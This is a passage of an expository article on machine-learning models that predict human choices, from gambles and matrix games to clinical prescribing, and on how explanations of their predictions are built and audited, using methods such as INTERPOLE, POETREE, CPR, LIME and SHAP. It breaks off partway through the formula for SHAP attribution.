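# Explaining the predictions of learned models of human decisions, and auditing the explanations

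## Predicting what people will do, and what it means to explain the prediction

A learned decision model is a computer model that predicts what people will choose. Researchers fit it to records of past choices. Given a description of a new situation, it returns a probability for each action a person might take. Psychologists and economists use such models to test theories of choice. In *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019) also mention using them to understand consumers and to build artificial agents that fit human preferences better. The most accurate of these models are neural networks with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers why a model made a given prediction. Researchers therefore study how to attach explanations to the predictions and how to check whether those explanations are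 true.

### From a situation to a probability

*Machine Learning for Modeling Human Decisions* (Reichman, Peterson and Griffiths, 2024) describes the model as a function that takes a choice problem as input and outputs a decision, or a set of probabilities over the possible decisions. The function can be written as P(a | s), the probability of action a in situation s, where the probabilities of all the available actions add up to one. A learning algorithm adjusts the function's parameters until the predicted probabilities are as close as possible to the recorded choices. Researchers then test the model on problems that were not used to fit it.

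The records can differ widely. In a laboratory study of gambles, the situation is a list of payoffs and probabilities, the actions are "take A" and "take B", and the experimenter knows everything that the participant saw. In a hospital's prescription records, the situation is whatever the file contains about a patient (age, test results, earlier drugs), and the actions are the drugs that the doctor might order. The doctor usually knew things that the file omits, such as how ill the patient looked or what the pharmacy had in stock, and nobody can repeat the decision with one fact changed. Gambles therefore allow much cleaner tests, but prescriptions are closer to the settings in which someone would act on an explanation.

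The example throughout is a gamble from *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025). Option A pays $27 for sure. Option B pays $25 with probability 0.9 and $92 with probability 0.1. The expected value of B, its average payoff over many plays, is 0.9 × 25 + 0.1 × 92 = $31.70, which is $4.70 more than A pays. A conventional network receives only the numbers, {1, 27} and {0.9, 25; 0.1, 92}, while a language model receives the problem as a sentence.

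A prediction for the gamble is a pair of shares, such as 60% for A and 40% for B (invented figures). This means that about 60 out of 100 people like those in the records would take A, the sure money. Bourgin and colleagues predict a probability rather than a single choice because people differ from one another, and because the same person does not always choose the same way twice. If 50 of the 100 actually take A, the prediction is off by 0.10 and its squared error is 0.01. The usual score in this field is the mean squared error, which is the average of these squared errors over many problems. A score of 0.01 corresponds to a typical miss of about ten percentage points.

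### How the predictions became accurate

For a long time, hand-built theories predicted choices between gambles better than machine learning did. The best known is prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. It assigns a gamble the value V = Σ π(pᵢ)v(xᵢ), where v turns each payoff xᵢ into a subjective value and π turns each probability pᵢ into a subjective weight. If π gives a 0.1 chance more weight than 0.1, B's $92 counts for more than its probability warrants. A later model, BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools), starts from the difference between the gambles' expected values and adds the effects of several psychological tendencies.

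The networks lacked data. A public competition in 2015 offered only 90 choice problems. Bourgin and colleagues report that on these problems, standard learning algorithms using the raw payoffs and probabilities had mean squared errors between 0.055 and 0.074, compared with 0.0099 for BEAST.

To remedy this, they ran a larger experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The resulting dataset, choices13k, holds 242,879 judgments on 13,006 problems. Each participant worked through twenty problems, sixteen of them with feedback on how the gambles had turned out, and earned $0.75 plus a tenth of the winnings from one problem drawn at random. A linear regression had an error of 0.0402 on the full dataset, and the best network had an error of 0.0091. Some of the remaining error comes from noise in the data, since about sixteen people faced each problem and the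 share who chose each gamble is therefore a rough estimate.

*Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues, 2021) examined what the networks had found that the theories lacked. The researchers trained a series of networks on 9,831 problems from this experiment, each with looser constraints than the one before, and measured how often each network correctly predicted which gamble most people chose. A network with the form of expected utility theory, free to learn only how people value money, was correct on 81.41% of problems. One with the form of prospect theory was correct on 82.33%. A network with no constraints, which could use everything about both gambles at once, reached 84.81%.

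Even small gaps are notable here because the learned versions of the two classic theories already outperformed every formula that human theorists had proposed for them, and none of 21 other published theories did better than prospect theory. The largest single gain came from letting the value of one gamble depend on the contents of the other. In the running example, $25 may count for less beside a sure $27 than it would beside a sure $10. The amount of data also mattered, since the human-made theories still tended to predict better with datasets of the old size.

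*Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) applies the same approach to choices that depend on another person. In a matrix game, two players choose at the same moment, and the pair of choices determines what each of them earns. In the study, 4,900 people each played twenty such games, with a new partner every time and no feedback, producing 93,460 decisions across 2,416 games. The researchers trained a network to predict the choices from the payoffs alone, then scored the established theories on a scale where 0% is random guessing and 100% is the network's accuracy. Nash equilibrium, in which each player makes the best reply to a correctly anticipated opponent, scored 22%. The best behavioural model with one fixed set of parameters for all games scored 86%, and the score rose to 97% when small networks set those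 parameters separately for each game. Because 100% is the network's accuracy rather than perfect prediction, these scores don't show what the network and the theories both miss.

All of these models handle one type of task. Centaur, introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025), is meant to handle any psychology experiment that can be described in words. The researchers started with Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, and added new parameters equal to 0.15% of the original number. They trained these on Psych-101, a collection of 160 experiments rewritten as plain text, with 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 participants. Only the words that recorded a participant's response counted in the training.

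The score is the negative log-likelihood, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model assigned to what the person actually did. Lower is better. On participants held out of training, Centaur scored 0.44, Llama without the extra training scored 0.58, and a collection of specialised cognitive models, including prospect theory, scored 0.56. These scores mean that Centaur assigned the actual response a probability of about 64% on (geometric) average, compared with 57% for the specialised models. Centaur outperformed the specialised models in all but one experiment.

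The advantage also held when the task changed. In one experiment in the training data, people use spaceships to search for treasure. On a version with magic carpets, which was not in the training data, Centaur scored 0.51 and the specialised model 0.61. Binz and colleagues regard such a model as a step towards a unified theory of cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises theoretical objections to this reading.

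### Three things that "why" can mean

Suppose a network predicts 60% for the sure $27, and someone asks why. The question is ambiguous, and much confusion about explanations comes from answering a different question from the one intended.

The question may be about what in the model produced this output. Perhaps fitting left the network with a bias towards whichever option has fewer possible outcomes. A has one and B has two, so that bias alone could account for the 60%. This explanation doesn't involve anyone's psychology, and one would check it by varying the inputs or looking inside the network.

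The question may instead be why people took the $27. BEAST is useful here because it includes several possible reasons. Bourgin and colleagues describe it as allowing for four tendencies: to assume the worst outcome of each gamble, to treat all outcomes as equally likely, to attend to whether a payoff is a gain or a loss, and to avoid immediate regret. Assuming the worst favours A, since $27 is more than $25. Avoiding regret also favours A, since B pays less than A nine times in ten. Treating B's outcomes as equally likely favours B, whose payoff would then average $58.50. Attention to gains and losses favours neither, because every payoff is a gain. Two people can therefore take the $27 for different reasons, and the network's tendency to favour options with fewer outcomes need not match either person's reason.

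Or the question may be what would justify taking A. Expected value does not, since B's is $4.70 higher. Ordinary caution about money may not justify it either. If a chooser values each prize by its logarithm, a common way of modelling caution, A is worth ln 27 ≈ 3.30 and B is worth 0.9 × ln 25 + 0.1 × ln 92 ≈ 3.35, so B is still better. But if the chooser has no other money and needs $26 for the fare home tonight, A is sensible, because B would leave her stranded nine times in ten. That is a good reason to take A even if she never thought of it and nothing in the network corresponds to it.

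The answers also differ in the hospital. A model might predict an antibiotic because of a code for the ward, when the doctor prescribed it because a parent was worried, and the drug would be justified by a laboratory result that arrived the next day. The ward code matters to someone checking the software, but someone trying to change prescribing habits needs to know about the parent.

Accurate prediction does not by itself provide any of these answers. Reichman and colleagues give a mathematical reason why even a readable rule may be hard to find. Suppose a buyer takes a car if it has at least a certain number of the features on her private list. An algorithm can quickly find numerical weights for all the features that reproduce her recorded choices. But recovering a list of that simple form, where each feature either counts or does not, is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does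 it efficiently in every case. The result shows that one can have an excellent predictor and no practical way to turn it into the simple rule, though it concerns worst cases and does not establish that records of real choices are this difficult.

### Terms for judging an explanation

An explanation is *faithful* if it correctly describes what produced the model's prediction. For the network above, "A has fewer possible outcomes" is faithful. An explanation is *plausible* if people find it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. "Most people dislike risk, so most take the sure $27" is highly plausible but false of this network. Faithfulness concerns only the model, so even a fully faithful explanation may not reveal the motives of the people in the records.

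*Context* means the circumstances, other than the facts of a choice, that change how a person weighs those facts. The payoffs and probabilities are facts of the gamble, and the $26 fare is context. The fare changes none of those numbers, but it makes the two dollars between $25 and $27 matter more than the chance of $92. Laboratory studies tend to use the word more narrowly. For Peterson and colleagues, the context of a gamble is the competing gamble, while in the matrix-game study it means the layout of the payoffs. If context is the competing gamble, the $27 is both a fact about A and context for how people value B.

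The *identified context* is the context that a model or its explanation singles out as governing a prediction, and it may be the wrong one. An analyst can correct the error only if the right account is *identifiable*, meaning that no rival account fits the records equally well. A 60% share for A is consistent with both fear of the worst outcome and avoidance of regret. A second gamble that raises the chance of $92 to 0.6 might separate them, because fear of the worst outcome would still favour A while avoidance of regret would now favour B.

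*Auditability* is the degree to which someone other than the model's maker can check an explanation and catch a false one. Suppose the network's maker offers the plausible explanation about risk, and an outsider can submit her own gambles. She can rewrite A as an even chance of $26.99 or $27.01. This barely changes the money or the risk, but A now has two outcomes. If A's predicted lead disappears, that is evidence against the explanation. She could not have tested the explanation if the maker had published only it and the prediction.

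Auditors can also measure *simulatability*, which is how much an explanation helps a person predict the model's output on new cases. Or they can run a *planted-rule test*, in which they compare the explanation with the known true rule behind the decisions.

### Four views

Researchers disagree about where a trustworthy explanation should come from. Some hold that the model should be readable in each context, so that its own parameters show how it weighs the facts there, without a separate explanation. Others would train the most accurate model available and explain it afterwards, for instance with *attributions*, which assign each input a number for its contribution to a prediction. A more recent proposal is that a language model can give the reasons in its *chain of thought*, the reasoning text it writes before its prediction; Zhu, Xie and colleagues train a model to do this by rewarding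 accurate predictions. Critics of all three approaches argue that predicting a choice and giving reasons for it are not enough to explain it, because a model can match what people do, and produce sensible reasons, while working in a way that has little to do with how people decide.

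## The view that the model should be readable in each context

One way to obtain a true explanation is to build a model simple enough that it needs no separate explanation. Logistic regression is the standard example. It multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds the results to a constant called the intercept, and turns the total u into a probability with the function σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)). The explanation is faithful because it is this calculation. Anyone who has the weights can redo the sum by hand, without the maker's help, and see what each input contributed.

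People weigh the same fact differently in different contexts, as the gambling experiments showed. A fever may matter a great deal in a patient who has just arrived in intensive care and much less in one who has been on antibiotics for three days. A single set of weights has to average over the two patients. Supporters of readable models have therefore looked for models that can change with the context and stay readable within each one. Much of this work uses medical records.

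### Beliefs and decision trees

Hüyük, Tekin and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining by Imitating*, split a doctor's decision into two steps. Their method, INTERPOLE, which first appeared at a conference in 2021, assumes that the doctor holds a belief about the patient: a probability for each condition the patient might have. For Alzheimer's disease the conditions are normal functioning, mild cognitive impairment and dementia. After each visit the belief changes according to

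b_{t+1}(s′) ∝ Σ_s b_t(s) · T(s′ | s, a_t) · O(z_t | a_t, s′)

b_t(s) is the probability the doctor assigns to condition s at visit t. T is the probability the doctor assigns to the patient moving from condition s to s′ after action a_t, and O is the probability the doctor assigns to test result z_t in a patient with condition s′. The symbol ∝ means that the new probabilities still need rescaling to add up to one.

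The belief then determines the action:

π(a | b) = e^(−η‖b − μ_a‖²) / Σ_{a′} e^(−η‖b − μ_{a′}‖²)

Each action a has a reference point μ_a in the space of possible beliefs. The doctor is most likely to take the action whose reference point is closest to the current belief, and a larger η makes the choice more predictable.

T and O describe what the doctor believes about the disease and the test, and those beliefs may be wrong. Suppose, as an invented example, that a doctor declares patients healthy after two negative tests. Healthy patients test negative 90% of the time, and the doctor believes that sick patients test negative 30% of the time. Starting from even odds, two negative tests raise her odds that the patient is healthy to (0.9/0.3)² = 9 to 1, so she acts at 90% confidence. If sick patients actually test negative 60% of the time, the correct odds are only (0.9/0.6)² = 2.25 to 1. An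 analyst who assumes that the doctor knows the test's true error rates will wrongly conclude that she acts at 69% confidence.

Hüyük and colleagues ran a planted-rule test of this kind with a simulated doctor who underestimated a diagnostic test's rate of false negatives. INTERPOLE recovered the doctor's true threshold of about 90%. A method that first estimates the diagnostic test's real error rates put the threshold at about 70%, even though it reproduced much the same behaviour.

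They then fitted INTERPOLE to the records of 1,737 people in a long-running Alzheimer's study, where the task was to predict whether the doctor would order an MRI scan at each six-monthly visit. According to the learned beliefs, 6.5% of the patients had their scan late, and 19% of the scans would have given the doctor little information whatever the result. Nobody had recorded what the doctors believed, so these figures cannot be checked independently. All nine clinicians in a survey preferred the belief histories to the raw records, but this is evidence only that the explanations are plausible.

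The drawback of INTERPOLE is that the analyst must fix the list of conditions in advance. Hüyük and colleagues defend this by arguing that such lists already exist in medicine and that doctors think in terms of them. They also say that the method describes how a doctor effectively behaves and does not identify the doctor's real intentions.

Pace, Chan and van der Schaar (2022), in *POETREE*, object that a belief hides the link between what the doctor observed and what the doctor did. They instead use a decision tree, the form many clinical guidelines take. At each branching point, the probability of taking the right-hand branch is σ(w·x + b), where x contains today's observations and a summary of the patient's history. The leaf at the end of each path holds a probability for each action, an updated summary for the next visit, and a forecast of the next observations. The training algorithm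 starts with a single split and keeps each additional split only if it improves predictions on held-back data. To make the finished tree easier to read, they keep only the largest weight at each branching point, so that each branch depends on a threshold for one quantity.

The usual score in this work is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random case in which the doctor acted than to a random case in which the doctor did not, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In a simulation where the planted rule was to treat anyone with a positive result in the last three tests, POETREE scored 0.99 and INTERPOLE 0.84.

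Pace and colleagues also asked five British clinicians to rate, out of ten, how well they could understand each model. POETREE got 8.3 and INTERPOLE 7.3. A recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence step by step and carries a summary forward, got 0.3 even with attributions attached. The highest rating, 9.3, went to an ordinary decision tree that ignored the patient's history. When that tree predicted antibiotic prescriptions in intensive care, its AUROC was 0.50, which is no better than guessing.

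POETREE's weakness is its treatment of history. It summarizes history as a list of unnamed learned numbers, and its weights are the same at every visit. History can shift the threshold for temperature at a given branching point but cannot change how much temperature counts there.

### A new formula for each patient and day

Deuschel, Ellington and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Policy Recovery*, drop the assumption that one policy must cover every case. Their method, CPR for short, generates a fresh logistic regression for each patient on each day. It treats today's measurements, x_t, as the facts and everything that happened earlier as the context. An encoder g, which is a recurrent neural network, reads the earlier measurements and treatments and returns a list of coefficients:

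θ_t = g(x_1, a_1, …, x_{t−1}, a_{t−1})

A logistic model f then applies those coefficients to today's measurements. Writing θ_{t,0} for the intercept and d for the number of measurements,

P(a_t = 1) = f_θt(x_t) = σ(θ_{t,0} + θ_{t,1}x_{t,1} + … + θ_{t,d}x_{t,d})

The encoder does not take x_t as input. If it did, the coefficients would change whenever today's measurements changed, and nobody could read a coefficient as the effect of a higher temperature. Training adjusts only the encoder, since f has no parameters except those that g supplies. It searches for an encoder whose coefficients make the recorded treatments likely, with a penalty that pushes unneeded coefficients towards zero. The design assumes that doctors base their decisions on the patient's present condition and use the history to interpret it.

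In an example with invented coefficients, a patient's temperature is one standard deviation above average, and her creatinine, a substance in the blood that can signal kidney trouble when it is high, is two above. If she has not yet had antibiotics, the encoder returns an intercept of −0.5, a weight of 1.2 for temperature and a weight of 0 for creatinine. The total is −0.5 + 1.2 × 1 + 0 × 2 = 0.7, and σ(0.7) gives a 0.67 probability of antibiotics. If she is already on antibiotics, the encoder returns an intercept of 1.5 and weights of 0.2 and −0.8. The total is then 1.5 + 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 2 = 0.1, which gives a probability of 0.52.

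The two predictions are similar, but the reasons for them differ. With an average temperature, the untreated patient's probability would fall to 0.38, while the treated patient's would fall only to about 0.48. With average creatinine, the untreated patient's probability would stay at 0.67, while the treated patient's would rise to 0.85. A reader can calculate these probabilities from six numbers without running the model, so simulatability is high for any question about today's measurements.

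### Antibiotics and brain scans

Deuschel and colleagues tested CPR on MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records. They used up to six days of data from each of 4,195 patients to predict whether the patient would receive antibiotics, based on seven measurements such as temperature, white blood cell count and creatinine. They used the previous day's measurements as x_t because the database gives daily averages, which could include readings from after the drug had started to work.

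They left out haemoglobin, which earlier studies had included, because its correlation with haematocrit, another blood measurement, was above 0.95. When two inputs are that closely correlated, a model can shift weight from one to the other with almost no effect on its predictions, so neither coefficient means much by itself. With haemoglobin included, CPR's best AUROC was 0.80, compared with 0.82 for the best black box.

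The second task used 1,605 patients from the Alzheimer's study that Hüyük and colleagues had used, and again the model had to predict whether the doctor would order a scan. The table gives the AUROC on both tasks.

| Model | Antibiotics | MRI scans | Who reported the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain logistic regression | 0.57 | 0.66 | Deuschel and colleagues |
| INTERPOLE | none | 0.60 | Hüyük and colleagues |
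| INTERPOLE | 0.65 | 0.44 | Pace and colleagues |
| POETREE | 0.68 | 0.62 | Pace and colleagues |
| CPR | 0.82 | 0.72 | Deuschel and colleagues |
| Best black-box network | 0.84 | 0.72 | Deuschel and colleagues |

The comparison between CPR, plain logistic regression and the black boxes is reliable because one team ran all of them on the same data. On antibiotics, CPR scored within 0.02 of the best black box and far above logistic regression. Its lead over POETREE and INTERPOLE is much less certain, because Deuschel and colleagues copied those scores from the earlier papers. Pace and colleagues used slightly different intensive-care data (4,222 patients and eight measurements), and their recurrent neural network scored only 0.67 on antibiotics. Deuschel and colleagues got 0.83 from a similar network. Differences in the data or training changed the score of the same type of model by 0.16,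 which is more than CPR's lead over POETREE. POETREE also matched the black box in its own study.

The scan task needed little context. Deuschel and colleagues fitted a separate logistic regression for every combination of inputs at each visit, with no encoder, and reached 0.71. They raised CPR's score to 0.763 by giving its encoder each patient's age and gender.

For antibiotics, the model's coefficients depended heavily on context. The researchers plotted the coefficients for every patient and day, with similar sets placed close together, and found three clusters. One held the first day of every stay, when there is no history and all patients get the same coefficients. In the second, 99.8% of cases had received antibiotics the day before, and in the third, 99.3% had not. The intercept was positive for patients already on antibiotics and negative for the rest, so treatment tended to continue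 once it had begun. The weight on temperature also differed between these two groups, and for patients already on antibiotics, high creatinine counted against continuing.

Deuschel and colleagues interpret this as a change in the doctors' priorities, from finding and treating an infection to watching for side effects, including kidney damage. That is sensible, although yesterday's prescription may only be a proxy for something else the doctors knew. The study also doesn't show how much of CPR's lead over logistic regression comes from yesterday's prescription alone. The researchers fitted two separate models, one for patients with a prescription the day before and one for those without, and found that the coefficients resembled the averages of the two clusters. But they don't report an AUROC for that pair of models. If it were close to 0.82, a reader could use two fixed formulas instead of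 a model with an encoder.

Some of their claims concern very small groups. They say that CPR picks out patients whom doctors take off antibiotics because of high creatinine, but the training data contained only seven such observations. A claim about patients under 20 rests on nine held-out observations.

### A test with known coefficients

Hospital records cannot show whether CPR's coefficients are the right ones, because nobody knows how the doctors really weighed the measurements. Deuschel and colleagues therefore simulated a decision-maker whose weights they had set themselves. In the basic version, the probability of acting at step t is σ(θ_t x_t), and the coefficient depends on what happened four steps earlier:

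θ_t = x_{t−4} · (2a_{t−4} − 1) + t/15

The term in brackets is +1 if the decision-maker acted four steps ago and −1 if not. Suppose x was 1.5 at that time and it is now step 9 of 15. The coefficient is 1.5 + 0.6 = 2.1 if the decision-maker acted then, and −1.5 + 0.6 = −0.9 if not. The same observation now therefore makes action more likely in the first case and less likely in the second, and no fixed weight could capture both effects.

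The researchers trained CPR and an ordinary recurrent network on 200 simulated sequences. CPR outputs its coefficients directly. For the network, they estimated the coefficients afterwards by measuring how much a small change in x_t changed its output, a simple attribution method. CPR's coefficients and predicted probabilities both correlated more closely with the true values than the network's did. In another simulation, the decision-maker followed a sharp threshold that reversed depending on the previous observation, and CPR approximated that rule well too.

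The simulations are the best evidence that CPR can recover the weights behind a decision, but the main one used a rule of exactly the form that CPR assumes, with a logistic choice and coefficients that depend on recorded history. It does not show how CPR's coefficients would behave if context such as a worried parent were missing from the records.

### The encoder stays opaque

CPR makes only part of its calculation readable. In the example above, a reader can see that creatinine has a weight of −0.8 today but not what in the patient's history led to it, because the encoder that produces the weight is as opaque as any other neural network. Deuschel and colleagues noticed the role of prior prescriptions only by plotting the coefficients of thousands of cases and comparing the clusters with the records. Readable models were supposed to make this kind of analysis of the finished model unnecessary.

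Their answer is a variant called CPR global, which also expresses the past as a sum. It works with the log-odds, the total that σ converts into a probability:

log-odds = θ_t · x_t + μ_t

μ_t = α β_{t−1} · [x_{t−1}, a_{t−1}] + (1 − α) μ_{t−1}

Here μ_t collects the contribution of the past, β_{t−1} is a list of weights for the previous day's measurements and treatment, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly older days fade. Substituting the second line into itself gives

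log-odds = θ_t · x_t + α β_{t−1} · [x_{t−1}, a_{t−1}] + α(1 − α) β_{t−2} · [x_{t−2}, a_{t−2}] + …

If α is 0.5, yesterday's term is multiplied by 0.5, the day before's by 0.25, and so on. Every past measurement and treatment now has its own entry in the sum. The best AUROC falls only slightly on antibiotics, from 0.82 to 0.80, and stays at 0.72 on scans. The largest entries almost always belong to the most recent observations, which supports the assumption that doctors decide mainly on the patient's present condition.

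This only partly meets the objection, because neural networks still produce θ_t and every β from the history. The sum shows how much yesterday's creatinine added to the total, but not why the network gave creatinine that weight for this patient. To explain the context fully, the encoder would also have to be readable. CPR allows this, since g can be any differentiable function, but Deuschel and colleagues used only recurrent networks.

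### Explaining a prediction by past cases

Instead of using coefficients, a readable model can keep the training records and predict from those that most resemble the new case. For the gamble between a sure $27 and a risky $25 or $92, such a model would find the most similar gambles in its records and average people's choices on them. The explanation is the list of those gambles, which anyone can look up.

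Hazard, Fusting and colleagues (2019) argued for this approach in *Natively Interpretable Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, on behalf of Diveplane, a company that sold the technology. Their first requirement is that one can trace every decision to the data that caused it. They concede that irrelevant inputs can severely degrade accuracy and that the measure of similarity is hard to choose. The choice of measure also affects the explanation, because two models with the same records but different measures will give different cases for the same prediction. An auditor therefore has to examine the measure as well as the cases.

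Psychologists have a theory with the same structure, called instance-based learning, in which people decide by recalling similar situations. *Towards Neural Network based Cognitive Models of Dynamic Decision-Making by Humans* (Chen, Chirra and colleagues, 2024) applies it to people who judge whether emails are phishing attempts. Each memory contains a situation, the action taken and how well it turned out. A memory is more active if it is recent, frequent or similar to the present email. The model turns each activation A_i into a weight P_i = e^(A_i/τ) / Σ_j e^(A_j/τ), where τ controls how strongly the most active memories dominate. The value of an action, V(a) = Σ P_i u_i, is the weighted average of its past outcomes u_i, and the model predicts the action with the highest value.

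Suppose someone has called two emails phishing, correctly for the last email (outcome 1) and wrongly for one four emails ago (outcome 0), and both resemble the present email equally. If activation fades with the square root of time and τ is 1, the two memories have weights of 2/3 and 1/3, so the value of answering "phishing" is 0.67. The context here is the person's own experience, and the model shows all of it.

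The formula for activation is fixed, however, and people may not follow it. Chen and colleagues replaced it with neural networks that learn how a person's past cases bear on the present one, and they report that these networks imitated people significantly better. One of them still assigns a visible weight to each past case. The most accurate model they built, a language model trained on the full text of each person's history, was also the least readable. Unlike in the antibiotic study, greater readability meant lower accuracy here.

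### Programs written by language models

A short computer program is readable too, and it can express rules that no weighted sum can. Cognitive scientists have long written such programs by hand to describe how people learn from rewards. Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, automated the search for such programs with FunSearch, a tool in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and an algorithm keeps the ones that score best. They scored each program by how well it predicted recorded choices. On data from three species doing the same kind of reward-learning task, the resulting programs predicted behaviour better than the best models scientists had written. A 2026 preprint, *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, presents DataDIVER, a general system for such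 searches.

The language model only proposes candidate programs, and the selected program can be run and checked without it. But the search does not favour readable programs unless someone asks for them. *Can LLMs be used to discover interpretable models of human and animal behavior?* (2025), a series of posts about the project, describes a trade-off between accuracy and readability among the candidates and says that the team chose the final programs mostly on accuracy.

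A readable program can also score well and still be wrong. In *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026) point to programs that use the outcome of a choice to predict the choice itself. People choose before the outcome happens, so such a program cannot describe how they decide, however well it fits. Their system, DisCo, scrambles the later data and rejects any program whose earlier predictions change.

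A second problem is that a program can fit well without its parameters being identifiable. If a program uses a learning rate and a sensitivity to reward only as a product, a person with values of 0.2 and 5 would behave identically to one with values of 0.5 and 2, and no record of their choices could show which of them learns more slowly. DisCo checks for parameters that are strongly correlated or hardly vary between people, and prompts the language model to simplify the program without them.

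Kwon and colleagues tested DisCo on planning, learning and memory tasks, using a score that penalises extra parameters. Lower scores are better. On the planning task, the better of two standard models scored 255, while different versions of DisCo averaged between 221 and 241. When they removed the check for impossible programs, the search tended to return models that broke the task's constraints, and the models' parameters matched independent psychological measures less consistently. These faults could be found because the code was readable, but finding them required a deliberate test.

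### Models built from the rules that people report

All of the models so far have a form that suits the analyst. In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2026) instead base the form on how people describe their own thinking. They study moral judgments about which of two patients should receive a kidney. In earlier interviews, participants had described shortcuts such as treating the number of dependents as "none" or "some", or counting how many features favour each patient. "Cognitively faithful" means that the model resembles the person's own thought process, which is a stronger claim than that an explanation is true of the model.

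Their model first edits each feature and then compares the totals:

H(x₁, x₂) = σ( Σᵢ hᵢ(x₁⁽ⁱ⁾) − Σᵢ hᵢ(x₂⁽ⁱ⁾) )

H is the probability of choosing patient 1, and hᵢ is a curve that converts the value of feature i into points. The curve may rise steadily, jump at a threshold or stay flat if the person ignores the feature. Cousins and colleagues derive this form from a few general conditions. One is that swapping the order of the patients should not affect the choice. Another is that the preference between A and C should follow from the preferences between A and B and between B and C. With the logistic σ, the model implies that someone who picks A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time picks A over C 88% of the time.

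A further version lets one feature serve as context by changing the curve for another. One participant, P4, seemed to consider the years of life that a transplant would add only when the patient had no dependents. In CPR, a rule like this has to be extracted from the encoder, whereas here it is part of the model. The version's scope is limited, because the researchers allowed only one context feature at a time.

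They fitted a separate model to each of 55 people in two studies. The models predicted held-out choices with an average accuracy of 90% in both studies, compared with 90% and 89% for ordinary logistic regression. For P4 the figures were 78% and 76%. Accuracy on real choices is therefore weak evidence that the richer model is closer to how people think.

The stronger evidence comes from simulated decision-makers with known rules. One of them gives a point to the patient who would gain more years, a point to any patient with dependents and a point to any patient who has waited more than six years, then adds random noise to the difference between the two patients' scores. If patient A would gain more years but has no dependents and has waited three years, while patient B has two dependents and has waited eight years, B leads by two points to one and the decision-maker picks B about 84% of the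 time. The new model showed both thresholds, at one dependent and at six years. Logistic regression, which has to treat two dependents as twice as important as one, showed neither threshold but was almost as accurate, at 74% compared with the new model's 76%.

Cousins and colleagues have not yet tested whether people understand or trust the fitted models. They also acknowledge that their conditions describe an ideal. People sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, or change their answer when the order of the options changes. A model that rules out such choices may be a better description of how the participants would like to decide than of how they actually decide.

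## The view that an accurate model can be explained afterwards

A model is readable because its form is restricted, for example to a tree with few branches or a sum with one weight per measurement. If people do not decide in that form, a less restricted model will predict their decisions better. The alternative is to fit whichever model predicts best and then calculate what each input contributed to a given prediction. This does not reduce accuracy, because the calculation does not change the model. The gain in accuracy over a readable model depends on the task, and was small for the antibiotic prescriptions but larger for the phishing emails.

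Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, add that an explanation method should need only to submit inputs to a model and read its outputs. The same method then works for any model, including types not yet invented, and an analyst can compare rival models on equal terms. They explained the predictions of a model that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. The explanations showed that the model relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training examples, almost all of them in the atheism class. An analyst could not have detected this from the accuracy score alone.

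Most such methods remove inputs and measure how the prediction changes. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) identifies 26 methods that work this way and shows that three choices define each one: how to remove an input, which output to measure, and how to condense the results into an explanation.

### Three attributions for one prediction

Suppose a network predicts whether a doctor will start antibiotics from two signs, fever and a high white-cell count. Suppose also that it gives a probability of 0.02 for a patient with neither sign, 0.98 for one with either sign alone, and 0.99 for one with both. A patient has both signs, and someone wants to know how much each contributed to the 0.99.

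The simplest method, leave-one-out, removes one input and keeps the rest:

φᵢ = f(x) − f(x without i)

Without the fever the prediction is 0.98, so fever gets 0.99 − 0.98 = 0.01. The white-cell count also gets 0.01.

Ribeiro and colleagues' own method is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). It creates variants of the case with some inputs switched off, runs the model on each variant, and fits a simple model g to the results. The explanation is the g that minimises

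Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g), where π(z) = e^(−D(x,z)²/σ²)

D(x,z) is the distance between the variant z and the original case x. A variant's weight falls with this distance, and the analyst chooses σ to set how quickly it falls. Ω penalises complicated explanations, usually by limiting how many inputs g may use. When g is a weighted sum, the weights on its inputs are the attributions.

With two signs there are only four variants, so LIME can use them all. If D² is the number of missing signs and σ is 1, the variants get weights of 1, 0.37, 0.37 and 0.14, and the best-fitting sum gives each sign 0.27. For the same patient and network, each sign gets 0.03 if σ is 0.5 and 0.485 if σ is very large.

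The sum also fits badly. With σ at 1, it predicts 0.53 for a patient with neither sign, while the network predicts 0.02. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a linear explanation may not be faithful if the model is highly non-linear near the case, and they suggest measuring the fit and reporting it to the user. When there are many inputs, LIME can try only a random sample of variants. Ribeiro and colleagues consider the method fairly robust to this sampling, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that users should not overlook the resulting uncertainty.

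Shapley attribution comes from game theory, where it divides the winnings of a team among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced the version known as SHAP. For n inputs, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

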